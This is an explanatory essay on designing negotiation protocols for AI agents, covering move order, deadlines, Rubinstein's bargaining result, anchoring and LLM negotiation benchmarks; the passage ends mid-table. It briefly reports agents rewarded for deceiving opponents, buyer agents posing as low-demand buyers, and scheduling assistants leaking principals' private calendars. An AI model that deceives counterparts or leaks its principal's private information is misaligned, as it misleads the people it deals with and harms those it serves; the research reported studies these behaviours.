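# Designing the Rules of Negotiation Between AI Agents: Move Order, Turns, Simultaneous Offers and Revision

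## What a negotiation protocol decides and how to judge one

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules under which two or more parties try to reach a deal. It fixes which moves each party may make, in what order, and when a deal is final or the talks are over. People mostly bargain by custom and rarely write such rules down. When AI agents bargain for them, whoever builds the system must either decide what counts as an offer, who may answer it and what ends the exchange, or leave those decisions to the agents. These rules used to be a topic for economists and a small branch of computer science. They became a practical concern once language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to negotiate for people and firms. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its *principal*. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) notes that Walmart automates some of its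 bargaining with suppliers, and that Microsoft has built a simulated marketplace where customer agents and business agents haggle and trade.

### Protocol, strategy and model

A protocol limits the moves an agent can make, and the agent's *strategy* is how it chooses among them. Under alternating offers, the most common protocol in automated negotiation, an agent can use its turn to make a proposal, accept the last one, or end the talks (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020, *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*). Opening at 95 and coming down by 5 each round is one strategy, and repeating 95 until the other side gives in is another.

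A rule can matter whatever strategy the agents use. Vente and colleagues extended alternating offers by letting an agent name a term it would never accept when it made a counteroffer. They simulated about a million negotiations with two simple strategies, one that proposed random acceptable deals and one that started from the agent's favourite deal and worked down. With both strategies, the added rule substantially reduced the number of messages without making the deals worse. The setup favoured the rule, though, because the researchers forbade exactly the terms the opponent most wanted, which made the information unusually valuable.

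Language models add a third layer, because the same instructions produce different strategies in different models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in a sealed-bid auction whose rules make an honest bid the best choice regardless of what others do. One model bid its exact true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though it usually came close. The mathematical guarantee of honest bidding applies only to bidders that work out their own interest, and the rules don't ensure that a given model will do so.

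Results can differ widely between models even when everything else is held constant. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations against the same simulated opponent. Where a deal was possible, the share of the available gain that a model won for its principal ranged from 19% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. A bad price may therefore be due to the rules, the instructions or the model, and a designer can only tell which by changing one at a time.

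### One sale, and the vocabulary of bargaining

If a good costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer, a sale at any price between the two leaves both better off. Their combined gain is 60, called the *surplus*, and the price only affects how they divide it. At 70 each side gains 30, while at 85 the seller gains 45 and the buyer 15. Each side's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept rather than have no deal, which is 40 for the seller and 100 for the buyer.

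Reservation prices depend on what else is available. If the buyer can get the same good elsewhere for 80, its *outside option* is worth 20 and it will pay no more than 80 here. The two agents then have 40 to divide instead of 60. A buyer's agent can therefore improve its position before the talks by finding such an alternative.

Delay also reduces the value of a deal. Economists express this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a gain for each round of waiting. At 0.9, a gain of 30 is worth 27 after one round and 24.3 after two. An agent with a factor near 1 is patient, and patience seems to help in real markets. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recounts a study of more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations between people on eBay, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

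An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the protocol allows a single offer, in which the seller names a whole-number price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. If the buyer's strategy is to reject any price above 70 and the seller asks 70, their strategies form an equilibrium. A higher price would lose the sale, a lower one would earn the seller less, and the buyer gains by accepting 70. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the buyer would regret carrying out, because if the seller asked 99 anyway, the buyer would gain 1 by accepting and nothing by rejecting.

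*Backward induction* removes such threats. The method is to find what the agent at the last possible move would choose, then work back one move at a time, assuming each agent foresees what follows. In the one-offer protocol, the buyer accepts 99, so the seller asks 99. A longer protocol adds one turn, in which a buyer that rejects the offer may make a final counteroffer. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.9.

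1. In the last round the buyer offers 41. The seller accepts, because 1 is better than nothing, and the buyer gains 59.
2. Seen from the first round, that 59 is worth 0.9 × 59 = 53.1 to the buyer.
3. The seller's opening offer must therefore leave the buyer at least 53.1. The highest whole-number price that does so is 46, which gives the buyer 54 and the seller 6.
4. The seller prefers 6 now to 1 later, so it offers 46 and the buyer accepts at once.

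One extra turn moved the price from 99 to 46, even though the agents never use it. Designers of negotiating software apply the same reasoning. The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) works backward from the deadline when it knows one. For talks without a last round, it uses a formula that the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived in 1982.

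These predictions make the strong assumptions that each agent knows the other's cost or value and cares only about its own gain. But since the first experiments in 1982, many people have refused low offers that would have left them slightly better off. Language models often refuse them too, unless their instructions tell them to maximise gains and nothing else, according to the studies that Albayaydh and Zhao review. So a seller's agent that asks 99 may well get nothing. Backward induction shows where the rules put the bargaining power, but it only sometimes predicts the price.

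### The decisions a designer has to make

Designing a negotiation protocol raises six questions, roughly in the order of the table below. The answers constrain one another. For example, if all agents submit offers at once, no agent moves first. The table gives the answers for three real protocols: the price negotiation that Zhang and colleagues use as a test, Erdogan and colleagues' auction with several buyers and sellers, and the monotonic concession protocol, a classic design described by Jennings, Faratin and colleagues in their 2001 conference keynote paper, *Automated Negotiation*.

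| Decision | Price negotiation (Zhang and colleagues) | Monotonic concession (Jennings and colleagues) | Double auction (Erdogan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens? | Either side, assigned in advance | Nobody | Nobody |
| How many turns? | Up to a fixed maximum | Until the proposals overlap, or neither agent concedes | One |
| Alternating or simultaneous? | Alternating | Simultaneous | Simultaneous |
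| What may a turn contain? | An offer, acceptance or rejection, plus a free-text message | One proposal | One price |
| What can agents revise? | Their offers, but only towards the other side | Their offers, by conceding or standing still | Nothing |
| How many parties? | Two | Two | Three buyers and three sellers |

Jennings and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protocol by how far an agent can revise a deal: it can only accept or reject fixed terms, it can change the terms, or it can add and drop terms, as when a car dealer includes a year's insurance to close a sale. Alternating offers can be extended to three or more agents if they propose in turn and any of them may accept the latest offer. This version is called stacked alternating offers. A designer also needs a *disclosure policy*, the rule for what each agent learns about the other's values and costs. Zhang and colleagues count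 this policy as part of the protocol, while Erdogan and colleagues vary it separately and keep the rules of interaction fixed.

### Five criteria, measured on the same sale

*Efficiency* is the share of the available surplus that the agents realise. In the sale above, it is 100% if they agree on any price from 40 to 100 and zero if the talks fail. Over many negotiations about a single price, it therefore equals the agreement rate. The measure is more informative if it also counts the value lost to delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a deal in the third round yields 48.6 of the original 60, an efficiency of 81%.

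The *division of surplus* needs its own number. The plainest is each side's share: at 85 the seller has 75% and the buyer 25%. Erdogan and colleagues use a score based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, who argued in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the product of the two gains. For a price p, a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

with zero for no deal. A price of 70 scores 1, 85 scores 0.75, and 99 scores about 0.07. The score is lenient near the middle and harsh at the edges, and it does not show who came off worse, since 41 scores the same as 99.

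*Exploitation* occurs when one agent gains at another's expense through the other's mistakes or through its own position in the protocol. It is harder to identify because an uneven price alone does not prove it. The clear case is a deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal, such as a buyer's agent paying 105. A tester can look for these deals by setting the buyer's value below the seller's cost, so that the sale should fail, and counting agreements. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 13 models 600 such cases. Twelve never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed once. Losses like this look rare in current models, at least against a simulated opponent, and the larger worry is a lopsided price within the range both sides would accept.

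Swapping the agents' positions helps show whether an advantage comes from the protocol or from the agents. If the price is 99 when the seller opens and 41 when the buyer opens, the protocol favors whoever opens. If one model gets the better deal whether or not it opens and whether it buys or sells, the other agent is weaker. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison possible by balancing their negotiations across both roles and both openers.

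*Cooperation* is hardly visible when agents negotiate only a price, because the surplus is fixed and they can only avoid losing it. It becomes visible when they also negotiate a second term. Suppose early delivery costs the seller 5 more and is worth 20 more to the buyer. A deal that includes it creates a surplus of 75 instead of 60, and the share of that extra 15 that the agents capture measures their cooperation. If the buyer proposes early delivery at 80, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 40. If the seller then counters with late delivery at 78, its gain rises to 38, but the buyer's falls to 22 and the total surplus falls by 15. Erdogan and colleagues call this type of counteroffer *extractive* and count how many occur per negotiation. The count is useful because it identifies agents that understand the better deal but still move away from it.

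*Stability* depends partly on whether an agent gains by breaking the rules or the deal. If the seller has agreed to 70 and a second buyer then offers 90, walking away earns the seller 20 more, so the first deal holds only if breaking it costs more than 20. The monotonic concession protocol has a related flaw. When two agents use the economist Frederik Zeuthen's strategy under this protocol, they reach a deal that neither could improve on without hurting the other. But an agent gains by departing from that strategy at the last step, as Jennings and colleagues point out, so designers cannot count on agents following it.

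A stable result should also survive a change of model or timing. If a protocol yields the even split of 70 with one pair of models but 92 after the buyer switches to another supplier's model, the protocol didn't really produce the even split. Jennings and colleagues quote a warning from the game theorist Ken Binmore that conclusions drawn for one set of rules may fail when the details change slightly. The change in result from 99 to 46 shows how slight the change in details can be.

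### Why agreement rates and even splits mislead

Developers like to report how often their agents close a deal. Suppose two protocols are each used for ten sales of the same kind. Under the first, all ten sales close at a price of 99. Under the second, five close at 70 and five fail.

| Measure | Ten deals at 99 | Five deals at 70, five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 50% |
| Efficiency | 100% | 50% |
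| Seller's average gain | 59 | 15 |
| Buyer's average gain | 1 | 15 |
| Nash score, completed deals only | 0.07 | 1 |
| Nash score, failures counted as zero | 0.07 | 0.5 |

The first protocol is perfect on agreement rate and efficiency, but buyers get almost nothing from it. They are better off under the second, even though half the money is lost, because the deals that are completed are perfectly fair. Which protocol is better overall depends on whether participants switch between buying and selling. If the same firms are sellers one day and buyers the next, deals at 99 bring each of them 30 on average, twice what they get under the second protocol. Consumers who only ever buy don't get that average, because they never receive the seller's share.

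A model can be good at reaching agreement without being good at getting favorable terms. Zhang and colleagues measured separately how often each model reached agreement and what share of the surplus it won when it did. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals, more than any other model, and won 52% of the surplus in them. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and won 70%. Some older models did far worse. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), any price between 225,000 and 235,000 dollars suited both sides. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini consistently closed at 225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus.

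However, judging a protocol requires knowing what both sides gained across all talks, including those that failed. The 70% that Claude Opus 4.6 won left 30% for its opponent, which is good for Claude's principal but doesn't show whether the rules are fair.

### From task announcements to free text

The first widely known protocol of this kind did not need to guard against exploitation, because all the machines using it were working on one shared problem and had no reason to mislead each other. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), Reid Smith described how computers in a network could share out work. A computer with a task announces it, others submit bids describing what they can do, and the computer that announced the task awards the contract. In Smith's example, processors look for sensors to track vehicles over a wide area. The processors need sensors that are well spread out, the sensors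 need a processor nearby, and the exchange of announcements and bids meets both needs.

That assumption fails once different owners build the machines. In *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) treated the rules as something the owners' engineers could agree on beforehand, knowing that each would then program its own agent selfishly. Their work of those years includes the example of a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers for each call. Suppose the lowest prices the carriers can profitably offer are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to guess its rivals' bids and ask for more than 18 cents, and it may guess wrong and lose a call it could have carried most cheaply. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, no carrier gains by misstating its price, but the caller pays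 20 cents rather than 18.

Research then moved towards agents that bargain over many terms with limited time and little knowledge of each other. The yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010 and plans its 18th edition for August 2027 in Kyoto. From 2015 to 2018, its agents negotiated in groups of three under stacked alternating offers, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). The contest mostly fixes the protocol and compares strategies, and its criteria for a good agent can differ sharply from a protocol designer's criteria for a good outcome. For example, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* rewards an agent both for the deal it gets and for how well it deceives its opponent.

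Those agents exchanged structured offers, whereas language models can bargain in ordinary sentences. Researchers soon built test environments for these models, then ran contests such as the one in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The models' skill has risen fast, and in *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5, by now an older model, matched or beat business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. Agents have also made real trades. For example, in Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of about seventy Anthropic employees without a preset negotiation protocol.

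When agents negotiate in free text, it can be hard to tell whether they have reached a deal, a problem that structured offers avoid. Albayaydh and Zhao first found that unstructured conversation succeeded much less often than a structured protocol, but much of the difference arose because their software had failed to recognise agreements in the transcripts. After they corrected for this, one model's success rate was about 97% in free conversation and 100% under the structured rules. The technical standards now spreading among companies do not supply such rules. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard from Google that lets one firm's agent find another's and send it messages and tasks. A company that uses it to connect its purchasing agent to a supplier's agent still has to decide who makes the first offer.

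## Choosing who makes the first offer

In the two-round example, the price dropped to 46 because the buyer had the last offer. Many negotiations have no last round that both sides know of, which makes the effect of going first easier to isolate. In 1982, Rubinstein solved the case where two agents can alternate offers indefinitely. Each agent knows the other's reservation price and discount factor, and their only reason to agree sooner is that a deal loses value with delay.

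### Rubinstein's result

Let the surplus be 1, and let d1 and d2 be the discount factors of the first and second proposers. Let x be the share the first proposer keeps when it makes an offer, and y the share the second proposer keeps when it makes one. Without a deadline, the talks after a rejection look like the talks at the start with the roles swapped, so x and y stay the same from round to round.

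1. If the second proposer rejects an offer, it can propose next round and keep y, which is worth d2·y now. It therefore accepts that much and refuses anything less.
2. The first proposer offers exactly d2·y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y.
3. The same reasoning with the roles swapped gives y = 1 − d1·x.
4. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

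These steps assume that the shares repeat, and Rubinstein proved that they must. Let M be the most the first proposer gets in any equilibrium free of empty threats. On its own turn, the second proposer can secure at least 1 − d1·M, so the first proposer can never keep more than 1 − d2(1 − d1·M). Solving M ≤ 1 − d2(1 − d1·M) gives M ≤ x. The same argument with the bounds reversed shows that the first proposer never gets less than x, so it gets exactly x in every such equilibrium.

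With both discount factors at 0.9, x is about 0.526. In the running example, a seller that opens asks 71.6, and a buyer that opens offers 68.4. The buyer has no reason to refuse 71.6, because accepting gives it 28.4 now, while countering at 68.4 would give it 31.6 a round later, which is also worth 28.4 today. The opener has an advantage because the other agent would have to wait a round to name its own price. That advantage is large when waiting greatly reduces the value of a deal, as the second row below shows.

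| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Price if the seller opens | Price if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 96.3 | 90.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 49.4 | 43.8 |

Differences in patience can easily matter more than who makes the first offer. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 takes 84% of the surplus even when the buyer opens. Changing who opens moves the price by less than 6, while swapping the two discount factors moves it by 47.

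### Why faster rounds weaken the advantage

The discount factor applies to each round, and a round can last a day or a second. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value per day. If the agents exchange one offer a day, the two possible prices differ by 3.2. With one offer an hour, the discount factor per round rises to 0.9956 and the prices become 70.07 and 69.93. With one offer every ten seconds, the prices differ by less than 0.001.

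Unequal patience still affects the price as the rounds get shorter. If the buyer loses 20% of its gain with each day of waiting and the seller loses 10%, the price settles near 80.8, whichever side makes the first offer. When software trades offers in seconds, the actual loss from delay therefore makes move order almost irrelevant, but it still matters which side loses less by waiting.

However, a language model acts on the instructions it is given about delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) distinguish a principal's real loss from waiting from the discount factor in its agent's prompt. An agent given a factor of 0.9 per round has reason to act as if the deal lost a tenth of its value with each exchange, even if the exchange takes two seconds. A careless prompt can therefore restore an opener's advantage that the small real loss from delay had removed.

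### Anchoring

In Rubinstein's model, the seller can't influence the buyer's counteroffer by opening with an excessive price. If the seller opened at 95, the buyer would refuse and counter at 68.4, as it would after any other excessive price. Among people, an opening number tends to pull later offers towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. An anchored buyer might answer 95 with 75 and settle at 85.

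These two effects need separate tests. A tester can measure the value of the turn by changing which side opens, and the pull of the number by keeping the same opener and changing the opening number. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for a camera sale in AgoraBench, its set of simulated markets. The table gives the average price that three Google models paid as buyers.

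| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

Cutting the seller's opening price by 30 lowered the final price by 5 to 15, roughly a fifth to a half as much. Anchoring predicts this effect, and it appeared in all three models, though they are now very old.

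The buyer-first column is harder to interpret. Two models paid less when they opened, and Oh and colleagues suggest a first-mover advantage for buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more than it did in either of the other markets. The comparison also mixes the two effects. AgoraBench always sets the seller's opening price above the most the buyer would pay, so letting the buyer open both gives it the first turn and removes an unaffordable anchor.

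An agent can also fail to stick to the anchor it sets. In one AgoraBench negotiation, GPT-4o-mini offered 480 as the buyer, dropped to 475 and then 450, and later returned to 480 and closed the deal at that price. A seller facing such a buyer learns to ignore its offers, so the buyer gains little from opening.

### The cost of speaking first

Making the first offer can also hurt an agent, because the offer reveals something about it. Suppose the buyer in the running sale values the good at either 100 or 60, and only the buyer knows which. Both discount factors are 0.9. If the seller knew the value, the buyer would open at 68.4 if it valued the good at 100 and at 49.5 if it valued it at 60. The seller could therefore infer from an opening of 68.4 that the buyer's value is 100. A buyer with that value would prefer to open at 49.5, as if its value were 60. If the seller believed this, the buyer's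 gain would rise from 31.6 to 50.5.

A seller that opens has the opposite problem, because it doesn't know which buyer it faces. If it asks 71.6, the poorer buyer refuses and they lose a round. If it asks 50.5, the richer buyer accepts and the seller gives up about 21. An informed agent that opens risks revealing what it knows, while an uninformed one risks guessing badly. Which risk is worse depends on how readily the other agent draws conclusions from an offer, which has to be tested on the models.

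### An experiment with nine models

Liang and Xu built this kind of uncertainty into a negotiation over a supply contract. The seller produces units at a cost of 30 each, and the buyer resells them at 60. They bargain over the number of units and the total payment, alternating offers for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, though the seller knows that the two are equally likely. Both agents know everything else, including both discount factors.

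Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block, each model bargained with a copy of itself. They combined the two kinds of buyer with the two choices of who made the first offer and four pairs of discount factors, then ran each of the 16 combinations 15 times per model, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. In this setting, a deal for the wrong quantity wastes surplus, so efficiency depends on more than the agreement rate.

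| Measure | Buyer opens | Seller opens |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Efficiency before the cost of delay | 94.8% | 96.1% |
| Efficiency after the cost of delay | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Unit price paid by high-demand buyers | 42.89 | 41.80 |
| Unit price paid by low-demand buyers | 40.32 | 42.27 |

Who opened made little difference to whether the agents agreed. The gap in efficiency before delay is statistically significant, but most of it seems to come from one weak model. GPT-4o-mini reached an efficiency of only 72.6% when low-demand buyers opened, compared with at least 90.5% when the seller opened against the same buyers. That difference accounts for about 1.0 of the gap's 1.3 points. A designer using current models probably shouldn't expect to gain efficiency by letting the seller start.

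Opening also had little effect on how the surplus was divided. It raised the buyer's share by 1.3 percentage points, which would shift the price in the running sale by about 0.8. Theory predicted a small effect here too. In the equilibrium Liang and Xu use for comparison, which allows for the buyer's private information, the buyer gets about 47% when it opens and 43% when it does not. With the models, the difference was about a third as large, even though the prompts told both agents that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder.

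Stated patience mattered far more than who made the first offer. Buyers averaged 70.9% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when these were reversed. The experiment's design explains only 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation, and who made the first offer accounts for 0% after rounding. Much of the remaining variation is chance or differences between models. Buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models on both sides and 70% with Alibaba's.

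The models also responded to patience less than theory predicts. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller should have received about 13% but got 40%. This tendency towards an even split would also shrink an opener's advantage, which may explain why the models fell short of the predicted difference.

Move order did interact with patience in one respect. In Rubinstein's formula, an agent always gains by being more patient. Liang and Xu tested this by changing the discount factor in the buyer's prompt while valuing its results at a true factor of 0.9. When the seller opened, both high- and low-demand buyers earned the most on average with a stated factor of 0.7, but when low-demand buyers opened, they did best with the true 0.9. A firm that tunes its agent's stated patience should therefore do so separately for opening and responding.

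### What the buyers gave away

The shares in the table are nearly equal, but which side opened had opposite effects on the two kinds of buyer. High-demand buyers that opened asked for 77.8 units on average, and low-demand buyers asked for 41.6, so a seller could usually tell them apart from the first offer. Sellers that opened proposed 60.5 units, close to the midpoint, because they could not yet tell which kind of buyer they faced.

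High-demand buyers paid about 1 more per unit when they opened than when the seller did, and low-demand buyers paid about 2 less. The difference in price between the two kinds of buyer is clearly significant only when buyers open. Opening thus appears to have hurt high-demand buyers, who had reason to hide their demand, and helped low-demand buyers, who wanted the seller to know how little they could sell. A separate model classified only about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pose as low-demand buyers.

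The same sorting explains a result that could be mistaken for strong anchoring. Liang and Xu measured how closely the opening offer's terms predicted the final terms, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Correlation between opening and final terms | Buyer opens | Seller opens |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, all negotiations | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Quantity, high-demand buyers | 0.35 | 0.44 |
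| Quantity, low-demand buyers | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Payment, all negotiations | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Payment, high-demand buyers | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Payment, low-demand buyers | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Across all negotiations, the opening offer is much more closely tied to the final result when the buyer makes it, mostly because buyers with high demand open and end with large orders whether or not their opening offers influence the seller. Within each type of buyer, most of this difference disappears, and with high-demand buyers, the seller's opening offer predicts the result slightly better than the buyer's. A moderate link between first and final payments remains whoever opens. This link only suggests anchoring, since an agent that bargains hard will tend to start high and finish high.

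### Why the tests disagree

The AgoraBench prices suggest that the first number matters a good deal, but Liang and Xu's shares suggest that taking the first turn has little effect. Both can be true because of how the tests differ.

One difference is that Liang and Xu's prompts give the agents the production cost, the resale price, the profit formulas and both discount factors, so they learn little from an opening offer that they could not work out themselves. A purchasing agent in a real market usually lacks those figures, so it has more reason to treat the first price as a clue to what the good is worth.

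The opponent also matters. A model that bargains with its own copy faces an opponent that anchors as aggressively as it does. Liang and Xu also paired the strongest models of the three companies with one another. Gemini 3 Pro tended to claim between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer. As a buyer, it got 54% of the surplus against its own copy but averaged 67% against the other two companies' models. Liang and Xu attribute the difference partly to opponents that did not match its aggressive anchoring. This advantage comes more from the model than from moving first, because Gemini moved first in only half of these negotiations.

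The effect of opening first can also depend on the opponent's rules. Zhang and colleagues had each side open equally often and report that the failures they identified do not depend on who opens. This does not show that the opener has no effect on price. Their simulator also leaves less room for anchoring. If the model opens and the opponent neither accepts nor walks away, the opponent draws its first price from the same distribution it would have used to open the talks. An extreme opening offer therefore cannot influence that price, as it might with a person or another language model.

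Liang and Xu limit negotiations to ten rounds, so the agent that did not open makes the last offer, which in theory can offset the advantage of going first. On balance, moving first seems in itself to gain current models a percentage point or two of the surplus when they know the basic figures. When they don't know those figures, the opening number's influence on later offers could be worth considerably more, but the direct evidence for that comes from three outdated models and a single product.

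### Separating the first message from the first offer

A protocol can let one agent start the talks without making it the first to disclose anything. A buyer's agent that asks for a quote on one unit has sent the first message, but the seller still has to name the first price. Rules that specify only who "goes first" don't determine who discloses first, and agents that write free text may decide this badly by mentioning a budget in the greeting.

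*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures such disclosures in scheduling. Five assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, arrange five meetings with three participants each. Each assistant starts by assuming a 50% chance that any given slot in another's calendar is taken. After each meeting, the researchers ask every assistant how its beliefs have changed. The privacy loss is the sum, over all slots, of how far a belief has moved from 50% towards the truth. If an assistant becomes 90% sure, correctly, about four slots and stays at 50% on the rest, the loss is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

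How much agents leaked depended heavily on the model. When every errand was equally costly to move, average leakage scores ranged from 5.3 for Llama 4 Maverick to 19.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores are probably underestimates, because a separate model that read the chats found more leakage.

Zou and colleagues also run simple protocols without language models. In one of them, IMAP, the participants send the meeting's initiator their cost for every slot, and the initiator picks the slot with the lowest total. The initiator moves first, and the rules place the burden of disclosure on those who answer. The initiator chooses a good slot because it has all the figures. In a price negotiation the same arrangement would be dangerous, because an initiator that knew the other side's reservation price could demand it.

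### Ways to assign the role

The simplest remedy is to choose the opener at random. In the running sale example, with both discount factors at 0.5, the price is equally likely to be 80 or 60, so it averages 70. This makes the rule fair before the draw, although one side still does 10 worse than the average in any single deal. The draw should come after both principals have committed to what they are trading. Otherwise, a buyer that loses the draw can cancel the request and submit it again.

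Choosing the first mover at random, with even odds, doesn't remove the advantage of being more patient. When the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.4, the average price is 93.4 and the buyer still gets only 11% of the surplus. If agents respond to stated patience as strongly as Liang and Xu found, a designer gains more by hiding each side's urgency from the other than by perfecting the draw.

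Firms that trade repeatedly can take turns making the first offer, which removes the luck of a coin toss. Over ten deals, tossing a coin each time gives one side at least seven openings about a third of the time, while alternation gives each side exactly five. But a buyer that knows it opens every second deal can place small orders when the seller opens and save large ones for the deals it opens. A random draw for each deal avoids this, and so does alternating separately within bands of order size. Neither method restores lost privacy, because a buyer that reveals its value while opening the first deal has also revealed it for the second.

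Letting the less informed side open may offset its disadvantage, but only slightly, judging by Liang and Xu's results. The uninformed sellers in their experiment got 47.2% of the surplus when they opened and 45.9% when they did not. The order affected buyers more. When sellers opened, high-demand and low-demand buyers paid nearly the same price per unit, which favoured high-demand buyers at the expense of low-demand ones. In theory, bargaining also takes longer when the seller opens, because an uninformed seller's first offer suits only one kind of buyer. In the experiment's equilibrium, 7% of the surplus is lost to delay when the seller opens and none when the buyer does. The models took about three rounds either way, so they gained nothing from letting the buyer open, but agents that inferred more from an offer might.

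A designer who worries mainly about anchoring can give both agents a common reference price before anyone makes an offer. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in a second version of their test, which used real Amazon products with their average and historical prices. All eleven models lost less surplus to cues in the opponent's wording than in the original version, and the researchers think the reference price partly shielded them. It might also weaken the pull of an opponent's first number, but that is a guess, because the price ranges changed at the same time and the test did not isolate opening offers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of the available surplus rose from 64% to 67% in the second version, while Qwen3.6-Plus's fell from 60% to 49%.

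## Setting the number of turns and the deadline

Two agents with no possible deal could exchange offers forever, so negotiating software needs a rule for ending talks. Vente and colleagues stopped their simulated negotiations after 400 rounds for this reason. But a limit also affects talks that would have succeeded. If both agents know which offer will be the last, the agent that makes it can give the other a choice between that offer and no deal. Both then have reason to plan for the last offer from the start.

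### How one extra turn can reverse the result

Backward induction shows the value of making the last offer. Let x(n) be the share of the surplus that an agent keeps when it makes an offer and n offers remain, including its own. Both agents have discount factor d.

1. With one offer left, the other agent must accept or get nothing, so the proposer keeps everything: x(1) = 1.
2. With n offers left, an agent that refuses becomes the proposer with n − 1 left. It would then keep x(n−1), which is worth d·x(n−1) now.
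3. The proposer therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

x(n) = 1 − d·x(n−1)

The table applies this to the running sale with d at 0.9.

| Offers allowed | Who makes the last offer | Opener's share | Price if the seller opens | Price if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opener | 1.00 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | Other agent | 0.10 | 46 | 94 |
| 3 | Opener | 0.91 | 94.6 | 45.4 |
| 4 | Other agent | 0.18 | 50.9 | 89.1 |
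| 5 | Opener | 0.84 | 90.2 | 49.8 |
| 10 | Other agent | 0.34 | 60.6 | 79.4 |
| No limit | Nobody | 0.53 | 71.6 | 68.4 |

At every limit in the table, the agent that makes the last offer gets most of the surplus, whether or not it also made the first. If the seller opens and a developer raises the limit from four offers to five because talks keep running out of time, the predicted price rises from 51 to 90.

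The swings shrink as the limit grows. The equation above has the solution

x(n) = (1 − (−d)ⁿ) / (1 + d)

which approaches 1/(1 + d), Rubinstein's share for equally patient agents without a deadline. With d at 0.9, the difference falls below one percentage point at 38 offers.

The last proposer's advantage depends on the time until the deadline, however many offers fit into it. If a deal loses 10% of its value per day, that advantage becomes negligible only when the deadline is more than about five weeks away, whether agents exchange one offer a day or one every ten seconds. Most automated negotiations end far sooner. Fast rounds remove nearly all of the opener's advantage, but in theory they give the last proposer nearly all of the deal's value, because the deal loses almost no value before the last round.

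An impatient agent benefits less from making the final offer. In the two-offer protocol, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 values its final offer at 24 today, so a seller that makes the first offer can ask for 76 instead of 46.

### Ten models with two, four and six messages

Erdogan and colleagues tested short message limits on ten models, from GPT-5 mini to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over the price of one item. The researchers chose 15 pairs of seller's cost and buyer's value, five each with a thin, medium and large surplus. They ran every pair with the seller starting and with the buyer starting, at limits of two, four and six messages. They also varied what the agents knew. With *full* information, both agents saw the exact cost and value. With *coarse* information, they learned only that a profitable price existed. In the *least* informed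 condition, they were not told whether one existed. Waiting did not reduce the agents' earnings, and the researchers told them in the prompt that they earned nothing extra for agreeing or for being fair.

The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Model, limit and information | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
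| GPT-5.1, two messages, full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

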